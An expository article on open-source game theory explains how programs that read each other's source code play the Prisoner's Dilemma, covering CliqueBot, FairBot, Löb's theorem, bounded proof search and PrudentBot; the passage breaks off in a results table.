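# Unexploitability and breadth of cooperation among programs that can read each other

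## Programs that read each other, and the two errors of a cooperation rule

Open-source game theory studies games in which computer programs play on behalf of people and can read each other's source code before they move. Much of the work concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two sensible players both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Reading code can help them avoid this, because a program can cooperate with some opponents and refuse the rest. Designers disagree about which opponents a program should cooperate with. Some want it to cooperate with every opponent that provably cooperates back. Others would also refuse opponents that cooperate with everybody, and others accept a small chance of being exploited in order to cooperate with more opponents.

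### The dilemma and the program game

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses the following payoffs, where the first number in each cell goes to player 1:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
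| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 either way, so it dominates cooperating. The same is true for player 2, so both defect and each gets 1, when each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that if the game is repeated and the players know the number of rounds in advance, every Nash equilibrium still has both players defecting in every round.

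Some people have argued for cooperating even in a single round. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the argument to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. If both players are fully rational and each knows the other is, they are similar reasoners in the same position, so they will make the same choice. That leaves two outcomes, 3 each or 1 each, and cooperating secures the better one. But nothing makes the two choices match. If player 1 switches to defecting at the last minute, player 2 doesn't find out and still cooperates, so player 1 gets 4.

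In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input and outputs a move. The players then collect the payoffs for the two moves. X(Y) denotes the move that program X makes when it reads program Y, so a match between X and Y produces the moves X(Y) and Y(X). A program might run forever without producing a move, so the game needs a rule for that case. Oesterheld assumes either that all programs halt or that a program that never halts plays some default move, such as defection. Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 article gave the program game its usual form. According to Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Tennenholtz admitted only "loop-free" programs, which always halt.

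A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing programs, meaning that neither player can raise their own payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's stays the same. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the idea and Tennenholtz with formalising it further.

The case for defecting compares two payoffs while holding the opponent's *move* fixed. This is fair in the ordinary game, where the opponent can't see what the player does before moving. In the program game, only the opponent's *program* is fixed, and its move can depend on the code it reads. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a player who swaps a cooperating program for a defecting one may therefore change the opponent's move from cooperation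 to defection. The player then has to compare 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, whereas against a cooperator in the ordinary game the choice is between 3 and 4.

### CooperateBot, DefectBot and CliqueBot

Three simple programs illustrate this. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, and neither uses the opponent's code. CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's source code matches its own, and otherwise defects.

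Several people have invented CliqueBot. Oesterheld finds it first in a 1984 paper by the economist Preston McAfee and in Howard's article, then in work by Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Tennenholtz in 2004. CliqueBot needs its own text to compare with its opponent's. Either the game gives every program a copy of its own code, or the programmer writes CliqueBot as a quine, a program that stores a description of itself as data and rebuilds its full text from that.

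Here is what each program earns against each of the others. The numbers are the payoffs to the program named at the left.

| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 |

DefectBot no longer earns the most against every opponent. Against CliqueBot it earns 1, while a copy of CliqueBot earns 3. Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium, in which each player receives 3, because neither player can gain by switching to another program. Any other program's text differs from CliqueBot's, so the opposing CliqueBot defects, and the new program gets 1 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates.

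Two DefectBots still form a program equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 1 against DefectBot. Reading code adds a good equilibrium without removing this bad one, and it is up to the players to coordinate on the good one. Two CooperateBots don't form an equilibrium, since either player could switch to DefectBot and earn 4.

CliqueBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because it cooperates only with its exact copy, and the copy cooperates too. Barasz and colleagues call a program X *unexploitable* if there is no program Y such that X(Y) is cooperation and Y(X) is defection. One opponent that exploits a program in a tournament is enough to show that the program is exploitable, but no number of good tournament results can show that it is unexploitable, because the definition covers every program that anyone could write. Showing that requires an argument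 from the program's code, like the one above for CliqueBot.

It is easy to write an unexploitable program. DefectBot is unexploitable because it never cooperates. CliqueBot improves on DefectBot only by cooperating with exact copies of itself. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, imagines a CliqueBot with an added comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program. The two versions work the same way, but their texts differ, so they defect against each other and both players get 1. The same happens if one player writes CliqueBot in C++ and the other writes it in Python. Among many players who all had the same idea, only those whose programs had identical text would cooperate with each other.

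The program could instead cooperate with every program on a list, such as its own copies and the commented version, but this works only if its author checks beforehand that every program on the list would cooperate with the program that carries it. Adding the list changes the program's text, and the commented CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It therefore defects against the program with the list, which cooperates with it, so the program with the list gets 0 and the commented CliqueBot gets 4. Barasz and colleagues also find lists unsatisfying because the author, not the program, does all the reasoning about whom to accept. They wanted a program that could work out for itself whether a stranger is worth cooperating with.

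### Cooperation as classification

A program that does this is a conditional cooperator: whether it cooperates depends on what it finds out about the opponent. One can think of it as a classifier. It takes in a piece of code and sorts it into one of two bins, "cooperate" or "defect", much as a spam filter sorts mail. And like a spam filter it can go wrong in two directions. It can cooperate with a program that defects, a *false acceptance*. Or it can defect against a program that it should have cooperated with, a *false refusal*. Crossing the classifier's move with the opponent's move gives four outcomes:

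| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier cooperates** | Correct acceptance: 3 each | False acceptance: classifier 0, opponent 4 |
| **Classifier defects** | False refusal of a program that cooperates anyway: classifier 4, opponent 0 | 1 each: a correct refusal, or a false refusal of a program that would have cooperated with a different program |

A false acceptance (the top right cell) is the same event as exploitation, so an unexploitable program is one that makes no false acceptances against any opponent.

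False refusals are more complicated because they occur in both cells of the bottom row, and the refuser does better than under mutual cooperation in one cell and worse in the other. When DefectBot meets CooperateBot, it refuses a program that cooperates with it. DefectBot's player receives 4, which is 1 more than under mutual cooperation, and the refused player receives 3 less. When CliqueBot meets the commented CliqueBot, each program refuses a potential partner, and each player receives 1, which is 2 less than under mutual cooperation.

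Only the second kind of refusal hurts the player whose program refuses. Designers dispute whether the first kind is a mistake at all, and some deliberately build programs that defect against CooperateBot. The two kinds need separate counts, because a single count of "cooperators refused" would rate a program that loses 2 points with each refusal the same as one that gains an extra point each time.

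In the bottom right cell, both programs defect, and the outcome looks the same whether the refusal was right or wrong. The refusal was wrong if a different program in the classifier's place would have reached mutual cooperation with the same opponent. No program can do that with DefectBot, so refusing DefectBot is always right. An exact copy of the commented CliqueBot would have cooperated with it, so refusing that opponent was wrong. Lost cooperation is therefore harder to detect than false acceptance, which shows up in the score.

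The sizes of the two losses give a first idea of how a cautious author might trade off the errors. A player who wrongly accepts an opponent loses 1, getting 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by defecting. A player who misses out on mutual cooperation loses 2. Suppose that a fraction p of opponents answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, that the rest always defect, and that the author can't tell which is which. Cooperating with all of them earns 3p on average and defecting against all of them earns 1, so cooperating is better when p exceeds one third. If opponents were like incoming mail, the author would only need to estimate p and set the filter accordingly.

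Whether a program cooperates can depend on the code of the program trying to classify it. CliqueBot, for example, cooperates only with its exact copy. Incoming mail is different, because although spammers adapt to filters, a given message is spam or isn't, whichever filter scans it. Barasz and colleagues give the extreme case by showing that for any program X, somebody can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Changing one character of X turns that opponent from a defector into a cooperator.

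The second reason is that the fraction p, which was a made-up constant, depends on the rule, because people choose which programs to submit based on what they expect to meet. If an author expects a rule that accepts everybody, DefectBot earns that author 4 and an honest cooperator earns only 3, so p falls. If the author expects CliqueBot, the best reply is CliqueBot. Much of a cooperation rule's effect is to make cooperative programs worth submitting, and a rule that lets some defectors through makes those defectors worth submitting. This is why so much of the literature requires programs to be unexploitable outright, where a statistician would accept a low error rate.

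### Tests that a defector can pass

CooperateBot is the clearest example of the failure. It always cooperates, so it loses to DefectBot and to any other program that defects against it. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the result of every pairing in a library of eight programs, and three of the eight defect against CooperateBot.

A program that has its opponent's code can run it to see what the opponent does before choosing a move. One such program in the library, TitForTatBot, runs the opponent against CooperateBot and then makes whatever move the opponent made there. It therefore defects against DefectBot and cooperates with a copy of itself.

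But TitForTatBot learns only how its opponent treats CooperateBot, which is a stand-in for TitForTatBot itself. OBot takes advantage of this. It runs its opponent once against CooperateBot and once against DefectBot, and cooperates only if the opponent cooperates both times.

1. TitForTatBot runs OBot against CooperateBot. In that trial OBot tests CooperateBot, which of course cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot, so OBot cooperates.
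2. TitForTatBot copies that move and cooperates.
3. OBot, meanwhile, runs TitForTatBot against CooperateBot and gets cooperation. Then it runs TitForTatBot against DefectBot. TitForTatBot defects, as it should.
4. OBot finds that TitForTatBot has failed the second test, and defects.

TitForTatBot's player gets 0 and OBot's player gets 4. (Duclaux and colleagues use payoffs that are each lower by 1, which doesn't change the incentives.) OBot defects because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with DefectBot, and TitForTatBot doesn't. OBot need not be designed to exploit TitForTatBot for this to happen.

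Stand-in tests also cause programs to refuse cooperation. Two OBots defect against each other because each runs the other against DefectBot and sees it defect, as any cautious program would. Both players get 1. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so if either player had submitted CooperateBot instead, both would have got 3. Such tests can also lead to accidental exploitation, as when TitForTatBot plays DBot. DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and makes the opposite move, so it cooperates with TitForTatBot, which defects against DefectBot. But TitForTatBot looks only at how its opponent plays against CooperateBot. DBot defects there, so TitForTatBot defects against it and gets 4.

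A deliberate attacker can do better than OBot with less effort. Suppose a program cooperates with everything that cooperates with some stand-in S. The attacker can write a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is exactly S and defects otherwise. This program passes the test and then defects in the real match. It needs only the text comparison that CliqueBot uses.

A program that decides whether to cooperate by checking how its opponent treats a stand-in can be exploited even when the stand-in is unexploitable. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove the same thing, so the two programs make the same move against every opponent. FairBot is unexploitable, but JustBot is exploited by a program that cooperates with FairBot's exact code and defects against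 everything else. Whether a program is exploitable can thus depend on its text as well as its moves, since opponents can read the text and treat two programs differently even when they behave identically.

Duclaux and colleagues conclude that if a player sees only how the other program behaves on a set of test inputs, the other player can change what that program does on every other input without anyone noticing. Tests deter cheating only if a program can't distinguish the real match from a test. In the program game it nearly always can, because it receives the real opponent's code as input.

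So the tester should run the opponent against the tester's own code instead of the stand-in, and make the move the opponent makes. Duclaux and colleagues use a program like this, called MirrorBot, as a probe inside another program. MirrorBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. If the opponent's move involves no randomness, MirrorBot can't be exploited, because it copies the move the opponent actually makes against it.

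Against its own copy, though, MirrorBot never makes a move. It runs the copy to find out what the copy does, the copy runs MirrorBot for the same reason, and this repeats forever. TitForTatBot avoided this only because its trial runs ended at CooperateBot, which doesn't run any other program. If a program that never halts counts as a defector, two MirrorBots get 1 each, even though both were designed to return cooperation for cooperation.

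Looking for a pair of moves that fits both programs' rules, instead of running the programs, does not help either. Two MirrorBots have two such pairs, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, while MirrorBot and a program that always makes the opposite of its opponent's move have none. Barasz and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier proposal of this kind.

There are two known ways to stop the regress without going back to stand-ins. A program can cooperate at random every so often without running its opponent, which cuts the chain of simulations. Or it can search for a mathematical proof of what the opponent will do instead of running it, as FairBot does. A proof can establish a program's output without executing the program, so the search can end even when the simulation would not. When two FairBots each search for a proof about the other, the outcome is not obvious, and most people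 get it wrong at first.

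## The case for cooperating with every provable cooperator

FairBot cooperates with any opponent that it can prove will cooperate with it, and it defects against all others. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate, which looks like a deadlock. Much of the case for FairBot rests on this result, because it means that a program can be as safe as CliqueBot and still cooperate with programs whose source code differs from its own.

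FairBot cooperates with any opponent that it can prove will cooperate with it, regardless of how the opponent's code looks or how the opponent treats other programs.

### Proofs about programs

FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A proof in PA is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule of logic. A computer can check such a list. "PA proves p" means that there is a proof ending in p. PA is only about numbers, but logicians can code any text as a number, including the source code of a program. "CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot" then becomes a statement about numbers that can have a proof in PA.

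Given the code of an opponent X, FairBot cooperates if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise it defects. FairBot needs its own code for this, which it can get the same way CliqueBot does.

Barasz and colleagues use this definition to show that FairBot is unexploitable, assuming that PA is sound, that is, that everything it proves is true. If FairBot cooperates with X, then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so X does cooperate. The argument assumes nothing about X, so it applies to every program.

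PA has no proofs of false statements, so FairBot can't find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. FairBot therefore defects, and both players get 1. Against CooperateBot the proof is short, because CooperateBot's code returns "cooperate" whatever its input. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and both players get 3.

### Löb's theorem

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, over several talks, what two FairBots would do against each other. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted that both would defect. The usual reasoning is that FairBot1 can't prove that FairBot2 cooperates without first proving that FairBot2 finds a proof that FairBot1 cooperates, and so on forever. On this view, no finite proof could contain every step,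 so both searches would fail.

This reasoning is wrong because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □p for the statement "PA proves p". Since proofs are texts and texts have number codes, □p is itself a statement about numbers, so PA can prove things about it. Löb's theorem is:

*If PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p.*

The arrow means "if … then", so □p → p is the claim "if PA proves p, then p is true". PA can't prove this claim for every p, even though we believe that PA proves only true things. Critch shows why using the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is false, though nobody knows it yet. If PA proved "if PA proves the Riemann Hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", then by Löb's theorem PA would prove the hypothesis, and PA would be unsound. In general, PA proves □p → p only when it also proves p.

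Let p be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Then □p → p means that PA does not prove a contradiction, i.e. that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Logicians get around this by adding the missing statement as an axiom. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

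FairBot defects when it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates. Proving that it defects against DefectBot therefore means showing that PA doesn't prove the false statement "DefectBot cooperates". This requires assuming that PA is consistent, so PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot and PA doesn't. PrudentBot needs such a proof because it also checks how its opponent treats DefectBot, whereas FairBot looks only for proofs of cooperation.

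Löb's theorem has a short proof. Suppose PA proves □p → p. A sentence can refer to itself by much the same trick that lets a program contain its own code, so there is a sentence Ψ that amounts to "if PA proves Ψ, then p".

1. Suppose PA proves Ψ. Then PA proves "if PA proves Ψ, then p". PA also proves "PA proves Ψ", because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that PA can carry out. Putting these together, PA proves p.
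2. We assumed □p → p, so if PA proves p, then p. Together with step 1, this gives "if PA proves Ψ, then p".
3. But that sentence is just Ψ. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so PA proves Ψ.
4. By step 1 again, PA proves p.

### Two FairBots that differ

The proof that FairBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself takes one line. Let p be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA can prove □p → p from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it proves p. Barasz and colleagues credit this argument to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. But exact copies make the same move, so there is only one move to prove, and CliqueBot cooperates with its exact copies too. Barasz and colleagues therefore also give a proof that doesn't assume the two programs are identical.

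Let A be "FairBot1 cooperates with FairBot2" and let B be "FairBot2 cooperates with FairBot1". PA proves each of these lines:

1. **□A → B, and □B → A.** These are the definitions of the two programs. FairBot2 cooperates if PA proves that FairBot1 cooperates with it, and the reverse.
2. **(□A and □B) → (A and B).** This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. **□(A and B) → (□A and □B).** If PA proves that both programs cooperate, it proves it of each one separately.
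4. **□(A and B) → (A and B).** This chains line 3 to line 2.
5. **A and B.** This is Löb's theorem with "A and B" as p.

So PA proves that both programs cooperate. Both find a proof, and each player gets 3. The regress doesn't arise because no line of the argument tracks what one program determines about the other's search. Line 4 only concerns what *would* happen if mutual cooperation were provable, and Löb's theorem lets us conclude from it that mutual cooperation is provable.

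No matching argument leads to mutual defection between FairBots. FairBot acts only on proofs of cooperation, so a proof that both programs defect wouldn't cause either to defect. CUPOD, however, cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects, and two CUPODs with long enough searches defect against each other.

Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions could use the same reasoning. Suppose two companies each have a policy of cooperating once they know the other will, and each has inspected the other's policies and staff. They could then sign a document predicting that both will cooperate, with the inspection records attached. Each company reads the document, concludes that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates. The document isn't a contract, and nobody enforces it. Like the argument above, this one looks circular. Critch and colleagues conjecture that Löb's theorem can be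 derived just as directly, by a proof that refers to itself.

No program can get 4 from FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program cooperates. This answers the objection that FairBot1, once it has its proof, should defect and collect 4. Critch imagines the two programs running in separate rooms and printing their moves at the same moment, so that what FairBot1 prints can't influence what FairBot2 prints. Even then, a program that switched to defection at the last minute would have different code, and FairBot2 would find no proof that it cooperates.

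Two FairBots therefore also form a program equilibrium. A player facing FairBot can get more than 3 only by exploiting it, which is impossible, so neither player can gain by replacing their own FairBot with another program.

### Partners that CliqueBot refuses

The five lines assume only that each program cooperates if PA proves that its opponent does. A FairBot with an added comment meets this condition, and so does a FairBot in Python facing one in C++. CliqueBot would defect against all of them.

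Two FairBots can cooperate even if they look for proofs in different systems. Barasz and colleagues show that they do so if both systems contain a common part that is strong enough for the Löb argument and can establish the needed facts about the two programs. Any proof of mutual cooperation in the common part is also a proof in both systems. Their example is a FairBot that uses PA+1 and a FairBot that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is *inconsistent*. The two systems contradict each other, but the programs cooperate because both systems contain PA.

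However, a program that cooperates with FairBot can still be exploitable, and the FairBot with the false axiom is an example. Suppose its opponent cooperates if PA proves a contradiction and otherwise defects. PA proves no contradiction, so the opponent always defects. But the false axiom implies that the opponent cooperates, so this FairBot proves that it will, cooperates, and gets exploited. Anyone who uses FairBot is therefore trusting its axioms.

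### A limit on proof length

FairBot as defined so far cannot be run, because if there is no proof that the opponent cooperates, a program that checks proofs one after another never finishes and so never defects. Barasz and colleagues avoid the problem by treating their agents as formulas of arithmetic rather than as running programs, and they point out that a programmer could limit the length of the search.

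In a 2016 paper, published in revised form in a logic journal in 2019, Critch worked out what happens when FairBot considers only proofs of at most k characters. Critch and colleagues call this program DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". In its simplest form, it checks every string of up to k characters, in alphabetical order, to see whether it is a proof that the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k), and defects if none is.

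DUPOC(k) is unexploitable whatever its limit k on proof length, because a short proof is as reliable as a long one. But a small k makes it cooperate with fewer programs. With k = 10, DUPOC defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof about CooperateBot fits into ten characters. Critch and colleagues think that a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, is plenty in any reasonable proof language to prove the equally simple fact that DefectBot defects.

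Two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate when k is large enough. Löb's theorem alone doesn't show this, since the proof it provides might be longer than k characters, but Critch proved a version for limited proofs. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its own copy". Suppose PA proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters then p(k) is true. Then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The definition of DUPOC(k) ensures that the example statement meets the condition in Critch's theorem.

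For large enough k, the proof fits within the limit because most of it is the same for every k. Only the number k itself has to be filled in, and raising the limit from a thousand characters to a million adds just three digits each time the number appears.

Critch defines a class of "G-fair" programs, which cooperate if they find a proof of the opponent's cooperation within a limit that grows with the length of the opponent's code. The limit grows because facts about longer programs tend to need longer proofs. Any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other once their limits are large enough, even if their code and limits differ.

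These results depended on assumptions about how efficiently a proof system can reason about its own proofs. Critch and colleagues assumed that the work needed to check a proof inside the system grows only in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues have since removed this assumption for a specific proof system by proving a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because the argument only has to check proofs far shorter than k. Their proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the bound takes up about 96,000 of the 159,000 lines. AI agents wrote most of the code, but readers only need to trust Lean's checker, the logic library underneath and ten definitions.

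The results show that DUPOC is unexploitable and that it cooperates with CooperateBot and with itself. The two cooperation results hold only when k is above some threshold, which nobody has calculated.

### CIMCIC

DUPOC searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues also consider CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". Against an opponent X, CIMCIC searches for a proof of the conditional "if CIMCIC cooperates with X, then X cooperates with CIMCIC", which seems easier to prove. If it finds a proof of at most k characters, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

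CIMCIC is unexploitable for nearly the same reason as DUPOC. When it cooperates with an opponent X, it has a proof of the statement "if CIMCIC cooperates, then X cooperates." The statement is therefore true, and since CIMCIC did cooperate, X cooperates too.

Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other when k is large, even though each has a policy of "I will if you will". A short proof that both cooperate could be extended by a few lines into a proof of the statement that each of them is looking for, and finding that proof would make them both cooperate. So if there is a short proof of mutual cooperation, they do cooperate, and Critch's version of Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. The same argument shows that CIMCIC and DUPOC cooperate with each other.

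Without a limit on proof length, CIMCIC's condition for cooperating is no easier to meet than FairBot's. If PA proves "if CIMCIC cooperates, then X cooperates", PA also proves that this proof exists. Since CIMCIC cooperates whenever such a proof exists, PA proves that CIMCIC cooperates, and therefore that X cooperates, which is FairBot's condition. With a limit, the two rules can differ, because the proof of the "if … then" statement may fit into k characters when the longer proof that X cooperates doesn't.

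The forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* starts from this kind of coincidence, in which definitions that looked new kept turning out to be equivalent to FairBot's. It asks whether any unexploitable program that checks only how its opponent treats it, and that cooperates with itself, must be FairBot. A commenter who had worked on the question with the AI model Claude found a counterexample, a program that cooperates if PA proves *that PA proves* that the opponent cooperates. It's unexploitable, by applying soundness twice, and it cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem. It also cooperates with FairBot. If PA proves that FairBot cooperates, then PA proves that PA proves it, so line 1 of the proof above still holds and the other lines follow. So the programs that can pass FairBot's test include some that follow a different rule, as well as FairBots in other languages.

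### Slow searches and unreadable programs

Searching for proofs in alphabetical order is infeasible in practice. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10^2000 strings of 1,000 characters. Oesterheld has therefore argued that programs should simulate each other instead of searching for proofs.

Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order in which a program tries the strings. If both DUPOCs happen to try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a tiny fraction of a second. In practice, programmers could use the heuristics of existing proof software, which doesn't try strings blindly. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs built this way could find cooperation on an ordinary computer, but leave building them as an open problem. They also concede that a search that is fast because it starts from the expected proof is fast only against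 the opponents that this proof covers. A programmer who relies heavily on this method has moved some way back towards agreeing on a program in advance. Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs in their own library would do, because running the searches would have been impractical.

Some opponents may have no usable proof that they cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that today's learning systems mostly store their strategies as neural networks with millions of parameters, which other agents can't interpret. Ordinary code can also be hard to verify, because by Rice's theorem no algorithm can tell for every program whether it behaves in a given way.

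Rice's theorem doesn't make FairBot unsafe, since FairBot doesn't have to classify every program correctly. It defects when it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it can defect against programs that would have returned its cooperation. If it can prove nothing about such a neural network, for example, both players get 1 instead of 3.

Critch and colleagues see some benefit in this. DUPOC rewards opponents only for cooperating *legibly*, in a way it can verify, so authors who expect to meet it have a reason to write code that is easy to prove things about. This is a good reply when authors can choose how to write their programs, but it doesn't help someone whose program is already a neural network.

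Lin and colleagues would write the strategies as source code and have a language model read and respond to the opponent's code. This handles far more programs than proof search does. But a language model can misread code, and FairBot is unexploitable only because its proofs are never wrong.

A program can prove things about an opponent that acts at random, as long as it can read the opponent's code. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that tries to prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it succeeds, cooperates with probability q. For q of at least one half and a large enough k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q = 0.95.

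### Why copying FairBot's judgment isn't safe

JustBot copies FairBot's decision about each opponent. It loses to the attacker from the previous section, which cooperates only with FairBot's exact code and so defects against JustBot.

FairBot tries to prove that X cooperates with FairBot itself, the program about to play. JustBot tries to prove that X cooperates with a third party, FairBot, which doesn't guarantee that X will cooperate with JustBot. The attacker gains nothing against FairBot because it cooperates with FairBot. A FairBot with an added comment is also safe, since its proofs are about its own text, including the comment.

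Barasz and colleagues show that JustBot is safe against the large class of opponents whose moves depend only on what PA can prove about other programs' behavior. Such opponents can't treat JustBot and FairBot differently, because the two behave identically. Barasz and colleagues also don't expect a program like JustBot to arise naturally. These points offer little reassurance to an author who expects deliberate attacks. JustBot's weakness also means that a certificate that some program cooperates with FairBot would be useful only to FairBot. Each program has to find its own proof, or at least check a proof about its own code.

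### The point lost against CooperateBot

FairBot gets 3 points against CooperateBot but could get 4 by defecting, because CooperateBot cooperates whatever its opponent does. If one opponent in five were a CooperateBot, FairBot would average 0.2 points less per match than a program that defected against CooperateBot and otherwise did equally well.

Someone who favors FairBot can answer that this is a different kind of loss from the others. FairBot's player still gets 3, as much as from any other partner, and nobody has exploited the program. Defecting would give that player 1 more point and CooperateBot's player 3 fewer. Defecting would also complicate the test, since the program would have to find out how its opponent treats others as well as how the opponent treats it. Barasz and colleagues consider whether FairBot's generosity is an advantage, but they reject the idea and count the lost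 point as FairBot's main fault.

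## The case for refusing unconditional cooperators

People who object to FairBot giving up a point against CooperateBot think a player should cooperate only when doing so gets the opponent to cooperate. With the standard payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's score by 1 point whatever the opponent does, while the opponent's cooperation raises it by 3, from 0 to 3 or from 1 to 4. If an opponent cooperates only with programs that cooperate back, the player can give up 1 point to gain 3. But CooperateBot always cooperates, so a player who cooperates with it gives up 1 point and gains nothing.

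On this view, a program should never let anyone exploit it and should cooperate only when that is what gets the opponent to cooperate. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), a workshop paper by the same six people as *Robust Cooperation*, calls it a flaw in FairBot that it cooperates with CooperateBot when it doesn't need to. The paper quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who wrote in 1987 that rational players should be able to exploit an opponent's bad play. In the forum post that announced *Robust Cooperation*, Patrick LaVictoire wrote that anything in nature that doesn't predict a player's move can be thought of as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot. In his example, a program that cooperates with every CooperateBot would make concessions to rocks for not falling on it.

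### Looking for an easy win first

The obvious way to improve FairBot is to have the program first search for a PA proof that the opponent cooperates while the program itself defects. If it finds one, it defects, and otherwise it follows FairBot's rule. A commenter on LaVictoire's post suggested this.

This program takes 4 points from CooperateBot, but FairBot defects against it. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the program cooperates, which requires PA to prove that the program's search for an easy win fails. PA can't prove that a search for a PA proof fails, because that would prove its own consistency. So both programs defect and each player gets 1. Two copies of the program defect against each other for the same reason.

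Limiting the search to short proofs doesn't solve the problem. PA can then prove that the search fails by checking every short proof, but this proof of failure gets longer as the limit rises. An opponent that stops searching before reaching it will defect.

LaVictoire had earlier described a program called Masquerade, which did almost everything he and his co-authors wanted but couldn't cooperate with the original FairBot. They found a better program only after two of them had written software to compute the outcome of a match. The software works from the programs' definitions in provability logic, so it doesn't have to search through proofs.

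### PrudentBot

The program they found is PrudentBot. Given the code of an opponent X, it cooperates if X passes both of these checks, and otherwise defects:

- **The cooperation check:** PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- **The DefectBot check:** PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The cooperation check is FairBot's rule, and it makes PrudentBot unexploitable for the same reason as it does FairBot. The DefectBot check is meant to detect programs that always cooperate. Barasz and colleagues prove how PrudentBot plays against four opponents.

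CooperateBot passes PrudentBot's cooperation check. It would pass the DefectBot check only if PA+1 proved that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. That statement is false, and PA+1 proves only true statements, so PrudentBot defects and gets 4.

PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot defects against it and both players get 1. For two PrudentBots to cooperate with each other, PA+1 must also prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PA proves from DefectBot's code that it defects, so PA would be inconsistent if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 has the axiom that PA is consistent, so it proves that PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates, and hence that PrudentBot defects.

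**FairBot.** The two programs cooperate, by the same argument as for two FairBots:

1. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so FairBot passes the DefectBot check. PA proves that FairBot passes, because it can check that proof.
2. With that check out of the way, PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot if and only if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot.
3. By definition, FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot if and only if PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot.
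4. So each program cooperates if PA proves that the other does. This was the starting point for the proof about two FairBots, and Löb's theorem again implies that both cooperate.

When PrudentBot plays a copy of itself, each copy passes the other's DefectBot check, because PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. Each copy then only needs a proof that the other cooperates with it. This is the same loop, so both copies cooperate.

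Here are the results next to FairBot's. Each cell gives the two moves and the two payoffs, with the program at the top of the column first.

| Opponent | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | cooperates, cooperates: 3, 3 | defects, cooperates: 4, 0 |
| **DefectBot** | defects, defects: 1, 1 | defects, defects: 1, 1 |
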